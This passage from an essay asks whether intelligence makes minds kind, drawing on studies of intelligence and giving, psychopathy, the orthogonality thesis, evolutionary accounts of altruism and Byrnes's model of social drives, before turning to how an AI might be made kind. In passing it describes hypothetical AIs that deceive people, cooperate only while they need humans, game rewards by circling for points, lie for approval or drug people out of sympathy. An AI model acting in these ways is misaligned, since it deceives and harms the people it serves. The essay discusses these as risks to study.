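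More intelligent men may simply have had more public-spirited parents. To check this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins, who had mostly shared homes and schools growing up. The twin with the higher score was still more likely to give and to vote, but the links were weaker. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with a 26 percent increase in giving and an 11 percent increase in voting. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, writes that in the published version of the study, shared background accounts for about half of the original link, and the twins' difference in car ownership isn't statistically significant.

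Voting and car ownership are poor definitions of kindness, and Elinder and Erixson claim only that these behaviors have a prosocial element. Petrova also points out that less intelligent people may help in ways that the registers miss, such as by volunteering locally or doing odd jobs for neighbors.

Elinder and Erixson also had survey answers from 581 men who rated their own altruism. Each extra standard deviation of intelligence was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more altruism, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in their altruism. A man with an IQ of about 145, three standard deviations above average, would still have about a one in three chance of being less altruistic than the average man, assuming the relationship stays linear and both traits follow a bell curve. A relationship this weak would offer little reassurance if he were about to gain control of the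 world.

Experiments with small sums of money have produced conflicting results. *Too smart to be selfish?* found that students with higher math scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, were more generous in dictator games. But among the earlier laboratory studies that Elinder and Erixson list, four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found they gave more, and two found no difference. Surveys have mostly found a positive link. So intelligence is probably linked to some kinds of good deed, at least in countries like Sweden, but the link is modest and depends on what researchers count as generosity.

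### Caring more or seeing further ahead

Even a strong link between intelligence and generosity would not show that intelligent people care more about others. Elinder and Erixson list several possible reasons for such a link. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that ethical reasoning may be a side effect of a highly developed intelligence, and other writers think that intelligent people are better at understanding what others need. But intelligent people may also give more because they can more easily earn the money back, because they want to show off their abilities, or because they see more clearly that people who help others tend to get help in return.

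Some evidence supports the explanations that involve caring. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (PsyPost, 2020) describes research in which more intelligent people helped more, partly because they were better at taking another person's perspective and felt more concern for others. Being a moral person also mattered more to how they saw themselves. But these findings are also correlational, and understanding another person's needs is as useful for exploiting them as for helping them.

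Repeated games make it easier to see what foresight can do without any kindness. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. Suppose that they each earn $3 in a round if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the other earns $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. After every round there is a 75 percent chance of another one. Now suppose that my partner will cooperate until I betray her, and never again after that. If I always cooperate, I can expect to earn

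3 / (1 − 0.75) = $12.

If I betray her at once, I get $5 now and $1 in each later round, which comes to

5 + 0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = $8.

So I cooperate, even if I care only about money. If the chance of another round fell below 50 percent, I would betray her, though neither she nor my feelings toward her had changed.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had people play repeated games in groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Higher intelligence had a large and lasting positive effect on cooperation. The effect was strong in games like the one above, where a player can gain now by giving up more later. The researchers also compared groups that differed in agreeableness, the trait they studied that is closest to kindness, and found that higher agreeableness raised cooperation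 only temporarily. These results are what we would expect if the more intelligent players cooperated mainly because they were better at seeing what was in their own interest.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew how intelligent their partners were, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent. In another game, where both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. A superintelligence would always be the more intelligent player in its dealings with people, so these findings may be more relevant to it than the high rates of cooperation among intelligent people who know nothing about each other.

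Foresight doesn't easily explain the Swedish charity records, because a man who gives to a large charity can't expect the people it helps to repay him. Income also explained little of the link between intelligence and giving. Perhaps intelligence makes people somewhat more concerned about strangers and considerably better at spotting when cooperation will benefit them. The distinction between concern and foresight matters for predicting what a powerful AI would do, because an AI that cooperates only out of foresight will stop when it sees that it no longer needs anyone.

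### Psychopathy

If intelligence alone produced kindness, it should do so even in people who lack the usual feelings toward others. Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of guilt, which psychologists measure as a matter of degree. Psychopaths seem to be about as intelligent as other people, though popular fiction often portrays them as brilliant. Ernest O'Boyle and his colleagues combined 48 samples in a 2013 meta-analysis and found no consistent relationship between general mental ability and psychopathy.

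Psychopaths and very altruistic people do differ in how they respond to other people's distress. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of brain research, reports that psychopaths react weakly to all emotional expressions, while people who donate a kidney to a stranger react strongly to fearful ones. The amygdala tends to be smaller than usual in psychopaths and larger in these donors. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that donors had lower psychopathy scores than controls and were more concerned about harm to others, but were no less loyal to their own groups. Rhoads and colleagues suggest that people vary along a single scale of how much they care about others, with psychopaths at one end and these donors at the other.

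An intelligent psychopath usually knows that other people suffer and that society disapproves of causing suffering. He could write a competent essay on why cruelty is wrong. His intelligence has given him this knowledge without making him care whether others suffer.

### Would a more intelligent mind discover that it should be kind?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that if intelligence and goals are independent in practice, and not only in principle, then we can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better, although most educated people believe that they are. He thinks people who accept the orthogonality thesis overlook this awkward consequence. He finds it strange to imagine an AI that has mastered human moral philosophy in order to deceive people, but has never used it to question whether it should be making paperclips. He accepts that such an AI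 is possible, but denies that its possibility is trivial.

Aaronson answers the objection that there were Nazis with doctorates by saying that most of them were second-rate academics who resented their more gifted colleagues. He names a couple of exceptions, including the physicist Pascual Jordan. He could have added Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won Nobel Prizes in physics before they campaigned against "Jewish physics". But a few examples of distinguished Nazis or distinguished opponents of Hitler can't settle whether intelligent people tend to be kind.

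Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can also explain why education improves people. Suppose a man dislikes cruelty but thinks fish feel no pain. If a biology course persuades him that they do, he may stop fishing because he already disliked cruelty. A sadist who learned the same fact might start fishing. Education could therefore make most people better simply because most people already have some concern for others. The evidence that it does make them better is partly confounded by family background. According to *Learning to give* (2026), influences that siblings share account for about a quarter of the link between education and formal prosocial behavior.

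Some moral realists make the bolder claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover objective moral truths and act on them. Häggström calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. These realists often cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. The realists argue that a fully rational person would see that this is absurd, and that a superintelligence would see just as clearly that paperclips aren't worth more than happiness.

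But Parfit's man isn't mistaken about the facts. He knows how much the pain will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it, so it isn't obvious what he would learn by becoming more intelligent. A realist can consistently say that his attitude is irrational and that no amount of intelligence would change it. Very intelligent moral philosophers still hold views that contradict each other, so at least some of them must be wrong.

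Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines what moral realists must assume to conclude that a superintelligence would act morally. A superintelligence might know the moral truth and ignore it, so realists also need internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialize in the foundations of ethics, about 65 percent favored realism and about 41 percent favored internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

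Dung argues that even the strongest version of internalism would not protect anyone. An amoralist, perhaps a psychopath, might teach ethics brilliantly and feel no urge to behave well. Strong internalists can accept that such a person exists, but they say that when he calls killing wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgment, because he has no motivation to act on it. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgment, which Dung says is not comforting.

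### Are moral learning and other learning entangled?

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest suggestion that doesn't depend on moral truths that force anyone to act. He thinks a mind may learn to respond to what matters morally through much the same abilities it uses to learn about everything else. If the two kinds of learning depend on each other, an AI with high general intelligence would normally become sensitive to moral considerations too, and engineers could not easily remove that sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. As evidence, he points to psychopaths, who seem to have some cognitive deficits alongside their moral ones. Railton claims, in effect, that an immoral superintelligence would not be the default, not that it is impossible.

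Dung replies that Railton's argument is about moral understanding, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A superintelligence might give better moral advice than any human and still want only to make paperclips. Like Häggström, Dung adds that such a system could be able to reconsider that goal but not want to.

People do seem to reconsider their goals, however, so Dung has to explain why an AI would be different. Dung suggests that the real final goals of humans are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up on reflection. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a cause. Dung also suggests that intelligence and goals may be linked in humans but separate in AI, because of how developers train it. In standard reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the reward function. Some game-playing systems have become very skilled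 at moving in circles forever because that collected points, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible goal.

Those systems had a narrow range of abilities, and Railton's claim is about general intelligence. Dung acknowledges this gap and says it remains an open question whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from almost any reward function. If only certain kinds of reward can produce such broad abilities, intelligence does place some limits on goals. Those limits might still not favor kindness. For example, learning to predict people could require a detailed model of what hurts them but no wish to avoid hurting them.

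If Railton is right, the kindness of intelligent people would be evidence of a general tendency, and we might expect it to appear in other minds that learn as broadly as humans do. The Swedish correlation can't show that intelligence would produce the capacity to care about others in a mind without it, because nearly all of the men in the study started life with the ordinary human form of that capacity. The correlation can only show what additional intelligence does for people who already have it.

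Psychopaths are the closest human test of that. They learn language, hold jobs and understand moral rules, but their intelligence doesn't reliably make up for their lack of concern for others. This favors Dung's view over Railton's, although psychopaths are a small and unusual group, and their minds are much more like other people's than an AI's would be. If Dung is right, the kind physicist shows that kindness can accompany intelligence, but developers could not rely on making a system kind by making it more intelligent. They would have to supply kindness separately, and to learn how from humans, they would need to know where people get it.

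## Where does human kindness come from?

Natural selection spreads traits that help organisms leave more descendants, so at first sight it should have eliminated kindness. An animal that gives away food has less for its own young. Darwin worried especially about sterile ants, which defend their colony but never reproduce. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why is it nice to be nice?* (2017), he at first considered this problem "insuperable, and actually fatal to my whole theory".

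Biologists have found several ways in which helping others can be an evolutionary advantage. These explain why a tendency to help might spread, but not what a helpful person wants. Hunger spread because animals that felt it ate enough to survive, but a hungry person may simply want food, without thinking about survival. Similarly, parental love may have spread because it kept children alive, but a mother can still want only her child's happiness. So an evolutionary explanation of kindness doesn't show that kind people are secretly selfish. It does suggest whom people will tend to be kind to, and what conditions were needed for kindness to arise.

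### Relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who may carry copies of the same gene. By Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping when

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient (both counted in offspring), and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, half-siblings 0.25, first cousins 0.125 and strangers about 0.

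Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. For a full sibling, rB is 1.5, which is more than the helper loses, so selection favors helping. For a half-sibling it is 0.75 and for a stranger 0, so selection favors not helping. A cousin would have to gain more than 8 for selection to favor the same sacrifice. The rule also solves much of Darwin's problem, because the ants that a sterile worker defends are mostly her mother and siblings.

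Elaine Madsen and her colleagues tested the rule on people in 2007. Volunteers in Britain and South Africa held a painful position, as if sitting on an invisible chair, and the longer they lasted, the more a particular relative received. They generally lasted longer for closer relatives. The theory behind the rule is more controversial than this result. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that Hamilton's approach was unnecessary for explaining insect colonies, and more than 130 biologists signed a reply, though neither side doubted that animals often favor their kin.

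People can't see each other's genes, so they rely on clues to tell who their relatives are. Debra Lieberman and her colleagues found in 2007 that people did more for a sibling the longer they had lived together as children, and if they had seen their mother caring for that sibling as a baby. An adopted child can provide much the same clues. Yudkowsky and Soares think this imprecision may have been important. They imagine aliens who could tell exactly which of their neighbors shared 50 percent of their ancestry and which shared 12.5 percent. Such aliens might never develop feelings of kinship that could extend to just anyone, whereas in humans, friendship, romance and family love blurred together into general goodwill.

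### Favors and reputations

Unrelated people can gain by taking turns to help each other, as the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1971. Even selfish players do this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they are likely enough to meet again. To see how likely, suppose that at each meeting either of two neighbors can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, and that they will meet again with probability w. If one neighbor stops helping for good once the other fails to help, and the other always helps, she can expect

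(b − c) / (1 − w).

If she takes the help and gives nothing, she gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when (b − c) / (1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to

w ≥ c / b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, cooperation can hold if the chance of meeting again is at least one third.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played repeated games against each other. The winner both times was tit for tat, a very simple program that cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. Vampire bats seem to do something similar. They regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson found in 2013 that the amount of food a bat had received from another was a better predictor of how much it gave in return than relatedness was. However, clear cases of reciprocity in other animals are rare,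 and biologists disagree about how much human cooperation it explains. Reciprocity works best in pairs, because in a large group, someone who stops helping to punish one cheat also hurts everyone else.

Reciprocity may also explain why people help strangers whom they will never see again. In 2011, Andrew Delton and his colleagues simulated agents who couldn't be sure whether they would meet a partner again. The agents evolved to be generous even when a meeting looked like a one-off, because wasting one favor on a stranger is a smaller loss than the years of favors they can miss by mistaking a neighbor for a stranger. Critics reply that people in experiments often cooperate even after the experimenters have told them plainly that there will be no second meeting. If Delton is right, though, people might still instinctively act as if they could meet again.

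Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 that people can also benefit from helping those who will never return the favor, if others notice and treat them better for it. For this to work in their model, the chance of knowing another person's reputation has to exceed c / b, again one third with the numbers above. Reputation matters more when people can choose their partners. In a 2007 experiment by Pat Barclay and Robb Willer, participants gave more when an observer could pick one of them as a partner than when the observer only knew what they had given.

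It is less clear how much people's generosity depends on whether anyone is watching. In a well-known 2006 study, people using an office coffee room put nearly three times as much into an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it as when a picture of flowers did. But when Stefanie Northover and her colleagues combined many such experiments in 2017, they found that pictures of eyes did not make people more generous.

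Even if kindness evolved because a good reputation is useful, caring about others may have worked better than pretending to, because people are fairly good at spotting pretenders. Someone who is sincerely fond of his friends doesn't have to keep up an act, so they can trust him with more. Soares considers this argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) and doesn't think it generalizes. Kind people presumably had more children because they formed alliances more easily, and he lists other ways to get the same advantage, such as having a long record of honesty or a mind that others can read. This seems right about minds in general, but early humans couldn't read each other's minds directly. For them, sincere feelings that showed in the face may have been the easiest way to earn trust.

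### Bullies

Among chimpanzees, the strongest male usually gets his way. Many human foragers don't let anyone do this. In the 1990s the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of several dozen small societies and found that their members ganged up on would-be bosses. They would ridicule such a man first, then disobey him, and if he was dangerous they might abandon or kill him. Boehm argued that, over thousands of generations, this favored people who could control themselves and had absorbed the group's rules as a conscience.

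Most of Boehm's evidence comes from societies that anthropologists observed in the last few centuries, and their ancestors may have lived differently. Some foragers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest coast, had nobles and slaves. His theory also explains restraint better than concern for others. A man who shares meat because his neighbors might otherwise kill him isn't kind, but his descendants might become kind if people who like sharing find it easier to do.

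The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks such killings tamed our species. He distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Wrangham and his colleagues estimated in 2006 that chimpanzees attack members of their own community at least a hundred times as often as people in small-scale societies do. But killings between groups were about as common in those societies as among chimpanzees. Wrangham's explanation is that men who planned ahead executed men who lost their tempers.

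In support, Wrangham points out that modern humans have smaller faces and lighter brows than their ancestors, much as dogs do compared with wolves. A Siberian experiment that began in 1959 bred foxes only for tameness, and some of the friendly foxes also developed floppy ears and white patches. Kathryn Lord and her colleagues weakened this comparison in 2020 by showing that the foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where some foxes already had such traits. Others accept that humans became tamer but give a different cause, such as women preferring gentler men. If Wrangham is right about the cause, the gentleness of everyday human life and the capacity for cold-blooded killing have the same origin.

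### Norms

People inherit culture as well as genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that groups differ in their rules about sharing, marriage and fighting, and that groups whose rules help them cooperate tend to grow, win wars, attract migrants and be copied by others. The rules also affect who does well within a group. In a village that punishes stinginess, someone who learns local rules quickly and feels ashamed to break them has an advantage, so culture can eventually affect which genes spread.

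To test how much such rules vary, Henrich and his colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru, who depended little on people outside their families, to about 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who had to hunt in large crews. Evidently no single instinct for fairness sets the amount. Critics such as Steven Pinker doubt that competition between groups is needed to explain this, since people also have selfish reasons to follow rules that their neighbors enforce.

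Culture also needs some natural inclination to build on. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that most 18-month-olds will pick up an object that a stranger has dropped and is reaching for, without being asked or rewarded. Children that age have had only a little time to learn from their parents.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the belief that everyone matters equally mostly to culture. They argue that this belief, largely in its Christian form, helped end slavery, and that it survived partly because it also drove Christians to send missionaries abroad. It saddens them that humanity may have needed such a specific religion. But universal concern may depend less on Christianity than they suggest. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC, and Buddhists taught compassion for all living things without believing in a creator. People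 seem to arrive at universal concern in several ways but often fail to act on it, like the many Christians who owned slaves.

### How might a brain produce kindness?

None of this explains what happens in someone's head when he sees a friend in pain. His genes can't contain an instruction to make his friend Maria happy, because his brain learned to recognize her during his life. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the learning subsystem stores the pattern for recognizing Maria, while the inborn steering subsystem issues rewards but can't interpret anything the learning subsystem has learned. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

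Suppose that Tom sees Maria. Inborn detectors respond to her face, voice and way of walking, and signal that Tom is thinking about a person. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns his attention away from his own body. Any stress his brain represents at that moment is probably Maria's. Tom's steering subsystem can't identify Maria's worry about her rent, but it can recognize stress and pleasure because it constantly processes his own. It then rewards or punishes him according to how Maria seems to feel, and more strongly if dealing with her seems important. Later, his brain can do the same when he merely thinks of her.

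Whether Maria's happiness feels good or bad to Tom depends on whether his brain has her down as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes divides the results into four drives in *Social drives 1* (2025):

| | How the other person feels in general | How the other person feels about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their happiness and dislike their suffering | Approval Reward: you enjoy being liked and admired, and dislike blame |
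| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy picking fights with them |

Byrnes thinks a single circuit produces all four. When Maria makes eye contact with Tom, his detectors fire strongly, and she is usually thinking about him at that moment. So the circuit often rewards him when she is pleased with him in particular, and he comes to want that as well as her happiness.

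Approval Reward also operates when nobody is around. In *6 Reasons*, Byrnes gives the example of someone saving up for a car. He thinks she usually enjoys saving, rather than just putting up with it for a benefit in three months, because she is proud of it and imagines telling her friends. People can likewise take pride in honesty that nobody will ever discover. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish wanting a good reputation, which only requires people to look as if they follow the rules, from feeling that they should meet others' expectations even when they expect nothing in return. Byrnes would trace much of that feeling of obligation back to Approval Reward.

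Only Sympathy Reward directly makes someone else's good a final goal, which is what benevolence requires. But Byrnes doesn't think it would be safe on its own. A person with only sympathy might slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people don't want to do this, partly because their friends would be horrified, and Approval Reward has taught them to care about that. He also thinks Approval Reward keeps sympathy going. The easiest way to stop feeling bad about a suffering friend is to look away, and people sometimes resist doing so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

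Yudkowsky and Soares offer a simpler explanation, in which empathy is a side effect of how our ancestors predicted one another. They used their own brains as the handiest model of another ape's, so imagining someone else's pain caused them some pain too. This is why people wince when a rock lands on someone's toe. Byrnes argues that a learned desire disappears unless real rewards keep supporting it. If he is right, people would soon learn that another person's injury doesn't hurt them, and the wincing would fade unless an inborn drive kept it going.

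Byrnes presents his account as a hypothesis. He is very confident about the inborn detectors and much less confident about the circuit he builds from them. In the discussion below *Social drives 2*, he acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark others as friends or enemies.

The neuroscience supports some parts of Byrnes's theory better than others. According to Asterisk, the superior colliculus, a region in the brainstem, is a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex, so the steering subsystem has its own source of visual information. Newborns also turn to follow face-like patterns. In a 2006 brain-scanning study, Tania Singer and her colleagues had people watch others receive painful shocks. When the victim had earlier played a game unfairly, men showed a weaker empathic response and more activity in areas linked to reward, which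 looks a lot like schadenfreude. But these results would fit many theories in which people care less about those they dislike, so the study doesn't show that Byrnes has the right circuit.

### Who counts as someone to care about?

Byrnes's detectors also affect who is in a person's moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings matter to that person. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that faces, gaits, speech and soft touch are enough to bring in family members but never bacteria. Flies and bees are in between. Someone may think of bees as little machines until her friends start to worry about them, and then she worries too.

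People can fail to sympathize with another person in several ways. They may not notice him, or may attend to his deformities instead of his face and not quite see him as a person. They may think of him as an enemy, as unimportant, or as happy with his lot. Since sympathizing with a sufferer is unpleasant, people have a motive to avoid it in one of these ways. A slaveholder who persuades himself that his slaves are content feels better at once, without giving anything up.

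Experience can change which strangers an animal helps, even in rats. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues found in 2014 that rats will free a trapped stranger if it belongs to a strain they have lived with, but usually not if the strain is unfamiliar. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. Byrnes cites this study but admits that rats could help each other without his circuit, perhaps because they find the sound of a happy rat rewarding.

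Human sympathy doesn't switch off as neatly as the table suggests. A reader of *Social drives 1* cites a survey in Afghanistan in which 65 percent of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. People may overestimate their own mercy, and some may have been thinking of religious duties. But if seeing someone as an enemy simply turned sympathy into its opposite, it is hard to see why so many would even want to say this. Perhaps people see a wounded man more as a person in pain than as an enemy.

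Another reader asks how Approval Reward could get people to start punishing rule-breakers. Punishing someone for lying impresses others only if they already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes suggests that people first learn to make this connection from ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister keeps pushing for sushi, Alice gets angry. Everyone learns that people get angry about what they care about, and anger at liars then becomes a way to impress people who value honesty. This is plausible, but it depends on how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't yet worked out.

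### Was evolution aiming at kindness?

Critics say that marveling at evolution for producing kindness is like shooting at a barn, painting a target around the bullet hole, and admiring the shot. They argue that evolution was not directed toward kindness, and that people single it out as the achievement only because they value it. The same process also produced crocodiles, which seem to survive without it.

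Evolution did not aim to produce kindness, which is a good objection to treating it as an engineer that solved the alignment problem. The objection doesn't affect the existence proof, which requires only that kindness arose in an intelligent mind. The lack of an aim could even be encouraging, since people who try to produce kindness might do better than a process without that goal. But it could equally mean that kindness was a fluke, and that trying to produce it would help little unless people knew what caused it.

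The objection is also weaker against claims about how children develop, because we can specify the outcome in advance. Before a baby is born, we can predict that she will probably come to care about somebody. So the objection doesn't undermine Turner and Pope's proposal to study how people come to have their values.

Soares argues that human niceness has many adjustable details, such as how far people take on a friend's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Different settings could produce something we wouldn't recognize as nice. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a second run of primate evolution would reliably produce kindness.

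Parrots are some evidence that kindness wasn't a one-time accident of primate evolution. Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern reported in 2020 that African grey parrots will pass tokens to a neighbor who can exchange them for food, even when they get nothing themselves. The ancestors of parrots and humans separated more than 300 million years ago, so helpfulness has probably evolved more than once. But blue-headed macaws in the same experiment mostly kept their tokens. Parrots and primates are also both social vertebrates with much in common, so this evidence doesn't show that kindness would arise in a very different kind of mind.

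### Kindness to people who can't repay it

The evolutionary explanations are uncomfortable because every formula in this section favors leaving a stranger to die when helping him would benefit neither the helper nor her relatives. Suppose someone could secretly help a dying stranger in a foreign country. The stranger is not a relative, so r is about 0. He will never meet his helper again, so w is 0. Nobody will hear about it, so helping can't improve her reputation, and no neighbors will punish her for walking past.

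The evidence about kidney donors suggests that some people would help him anyway, and Byrnes's account offers a reason. Tom's brain responds to a face and a voice without calculating whether the person can repay him. Help that once went mostly to relatives and neighbors can therefore reach anyone who sets off the same feelings. Much of what we most admire in human kindness may depend on this mismatch between what the drives respond to and what made them spread.

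The mismatch can also leave people and animals without the concern they deserve. Many people who would be distraught if their dog were hurt eat pigs that lived in misery, although pigs are probably about as intelligent and can obviously suffer. These people live with the dog and it looks up at them, but they never see the pig. The pig's dependence on its owner doesn't guarantee it protection either, because the pig is too weak for the owner to fear retaliation.

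Cruelty to outsiders may even have helped kindness to evolve. In simulations that Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published in 2007, neither generosity toward one's own group nor hostility toward other groups did well alone, but they could spread together, because groups whose members made sacrifices for each other won the wars that hostile groups started. The model depends on assumptions about how often ancient groups fought, and archaeologists dispute how often they did. Still, people devoted to their families and neighbors have carried out massacres, which is one more reason for Byrnes not to copy human drives wholesale.

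### What about minds that didn't evolve?

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolution produced knowledge and values together. A living thing has to keep itself going, and natural selection eliminates those that choose badly. Animals therefore evolved stand-ins for natural selection that reject a bad choice before it kills them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Perception works similarly, since an animal looks out for food and danger and ignores most other things.

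Heylighen concludes that real intelligence requires values. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, and everyday life offers far more possibilities. No mind could examine them all to find the one that best serves its goal. It needs a sense of what is relevant before it starts, and in animals that sense comes from their values. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis as a description of real minds, including today's language models, which learn values along with knowledge from human writing.

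If Heylighen is right about animals, that would explain why no animal resembles Bostrom's sand-counting AI, but it wouldn't show that intelligence brings kindness. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness at the most basic level, and traces wars and coups to the drive for dominance that came with it. A sense of relevance can also serve many purposes, since a con man has to notice loneliness as quickly as a good friend does. So the paper gives a reason to expect any capable mind to have some values built into how it thinks, but leaves open which ones.

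The argument implies that a mind that didn't evolve would have no inherited hunger for power, which Heylighen finds reassuring, but no inherited sympathy either. That mind would have to get any kindness from somewhere else, such as its training.

Heylighen's reassurance also depends on selection continuing to work differently on AI than on animals. He thinks AI systems are the opposite of selfish because people select them for being useful. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, however, expects competition between companies and between militaries to make AIs selfish. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay responding to him, concedes that this would be bad news, having assumed that natural selection was the most plausible way for selfishness to arise. If AIs came to evolve as animals have, Hamilton's rule would apply to them too. An AI's exact copies would be its closest possible relatives,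 with an r of 1, and humans would be unrelated to it.

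## Could a machine be kind without a human history?

An AI has no ancestors that reared young, traded favors or ganged up on bullies, so human evolution gives us no reason to expect it to be kind. But its makers could try to copy kindness from humans by copying a kind person's brain, building in something like the drives that make people kind, or training a system to imitate what people say and do. Copying the brain keeps almost everything about the human example, building in the drives keeps the mechanism, and imitation keeps only the behavior. The methods that keep more of the human example are further from working.

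### Copying a kind person

Whole brain emulation is the easiest of these to defend in principle. If the kind physicist's brain makes her kind, an accurate enough copy should be kind too, at least when first switched on. The engineers wouldn't need a theory of kindness, or even to know which parts of her brain it depended on.

The technology is nowhere near this in 2026. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A year later the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

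A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to emulate it. Biologists have had the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a simulation from the fly's wiring that correctly predicted which neurons make a fly feed when it tastes sugar, but it treated neurons as nearly identical and couldn't learn. Many of the brain's drives also depend on chemicals such as oxytocin, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. An emulation that modeled these chemicals badly might have the physicist's memories and skill at physics without her concern for other people.

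Byrnes considers brain emulation in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* and expects it to come too late. Once one group has a brain-like AI, the only way he can see to get a brain scan before rival groups catch up is for the AI to invent injectable nanobots that record trillions of connections from inside a living brain. Even then, it would take time to get the copy running without dangerous changes to its personality. He would much prefer that people develop brain scanning before brain-like AI.

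### Building in the drives

Byrnes himself plans to give a brain-like AI a reward function with versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the drives that make people enjoy others' happiness and good opinion of them. He would leave out their hostile counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and enjoy picking fights. In his model these only appear when the brain marks someone as an enemy, so programmers could fix that setting at "friend". He isn't worried that such an AI would give in to bullies, since sympathy for the victims is reason enough to oppose them. But the AI may still need a little spite, perhaps only during training, if it recognizes emotions in people partly by having them itself.

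To implement the plan, programmers would first need the AI to have concepts of human emotions that the reward function can read. Byrnes leans toward letting the AI watch a lot of video, then having programmers find and label the relevant concepts it has learned. Ordinary face and speech detectors would get it to pay attention to people. Watching videos could be enough for sympathy, but the people in them aren't reacting to the AI, so it would have to learn about approval from live conversations. The programmers could choose whose approval it cared about.

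Suppose they choose a man named Hugh. Hugh approves when the AI is honest, but also when it only seems honest, and seeming honest is probably easier to learn because Hugh reacts to how the AI seems. The AI might then happily lie for praise. Byrnes therefore prefers a kind of pride that starts from a person's own tastes. Someone who loves wine tends to admire wine experts, and then to feel proud of becoming one. An AI that hated being confused might similarly come to admire people who work out the truth and explain it, and take pride in doing that itself. Byrnes calls such an AI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that it resembles him. He would have it advise people on the dangers of later AIs and let those people make the decisions.

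The drives also have to be in balance. Byrnes expects that an AI with enough sympathy and no other drives would put everyone on heroin drips. Sympathy that was close to zero would have no effect. He argues that some strength in between should do good without overwhelming everything else, though he doesn't know what it is. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the two extremes, because sympathy might become strong enough to make the AI drug people before it was strong enough to make the AI reliably useful.

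The human drives have also only ever worked in a human body and culture, at human speed. Children spend years weaker than the people around them, and they learn what others feel from thousands of quick exchanges of looks and words. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could get through an 18-year childhood in about 66 days, and a one-second smile would seem to it to last 100 seconds. Its makers could slow it down, but they would have to keep it slow while their competitors ran theirs faster.

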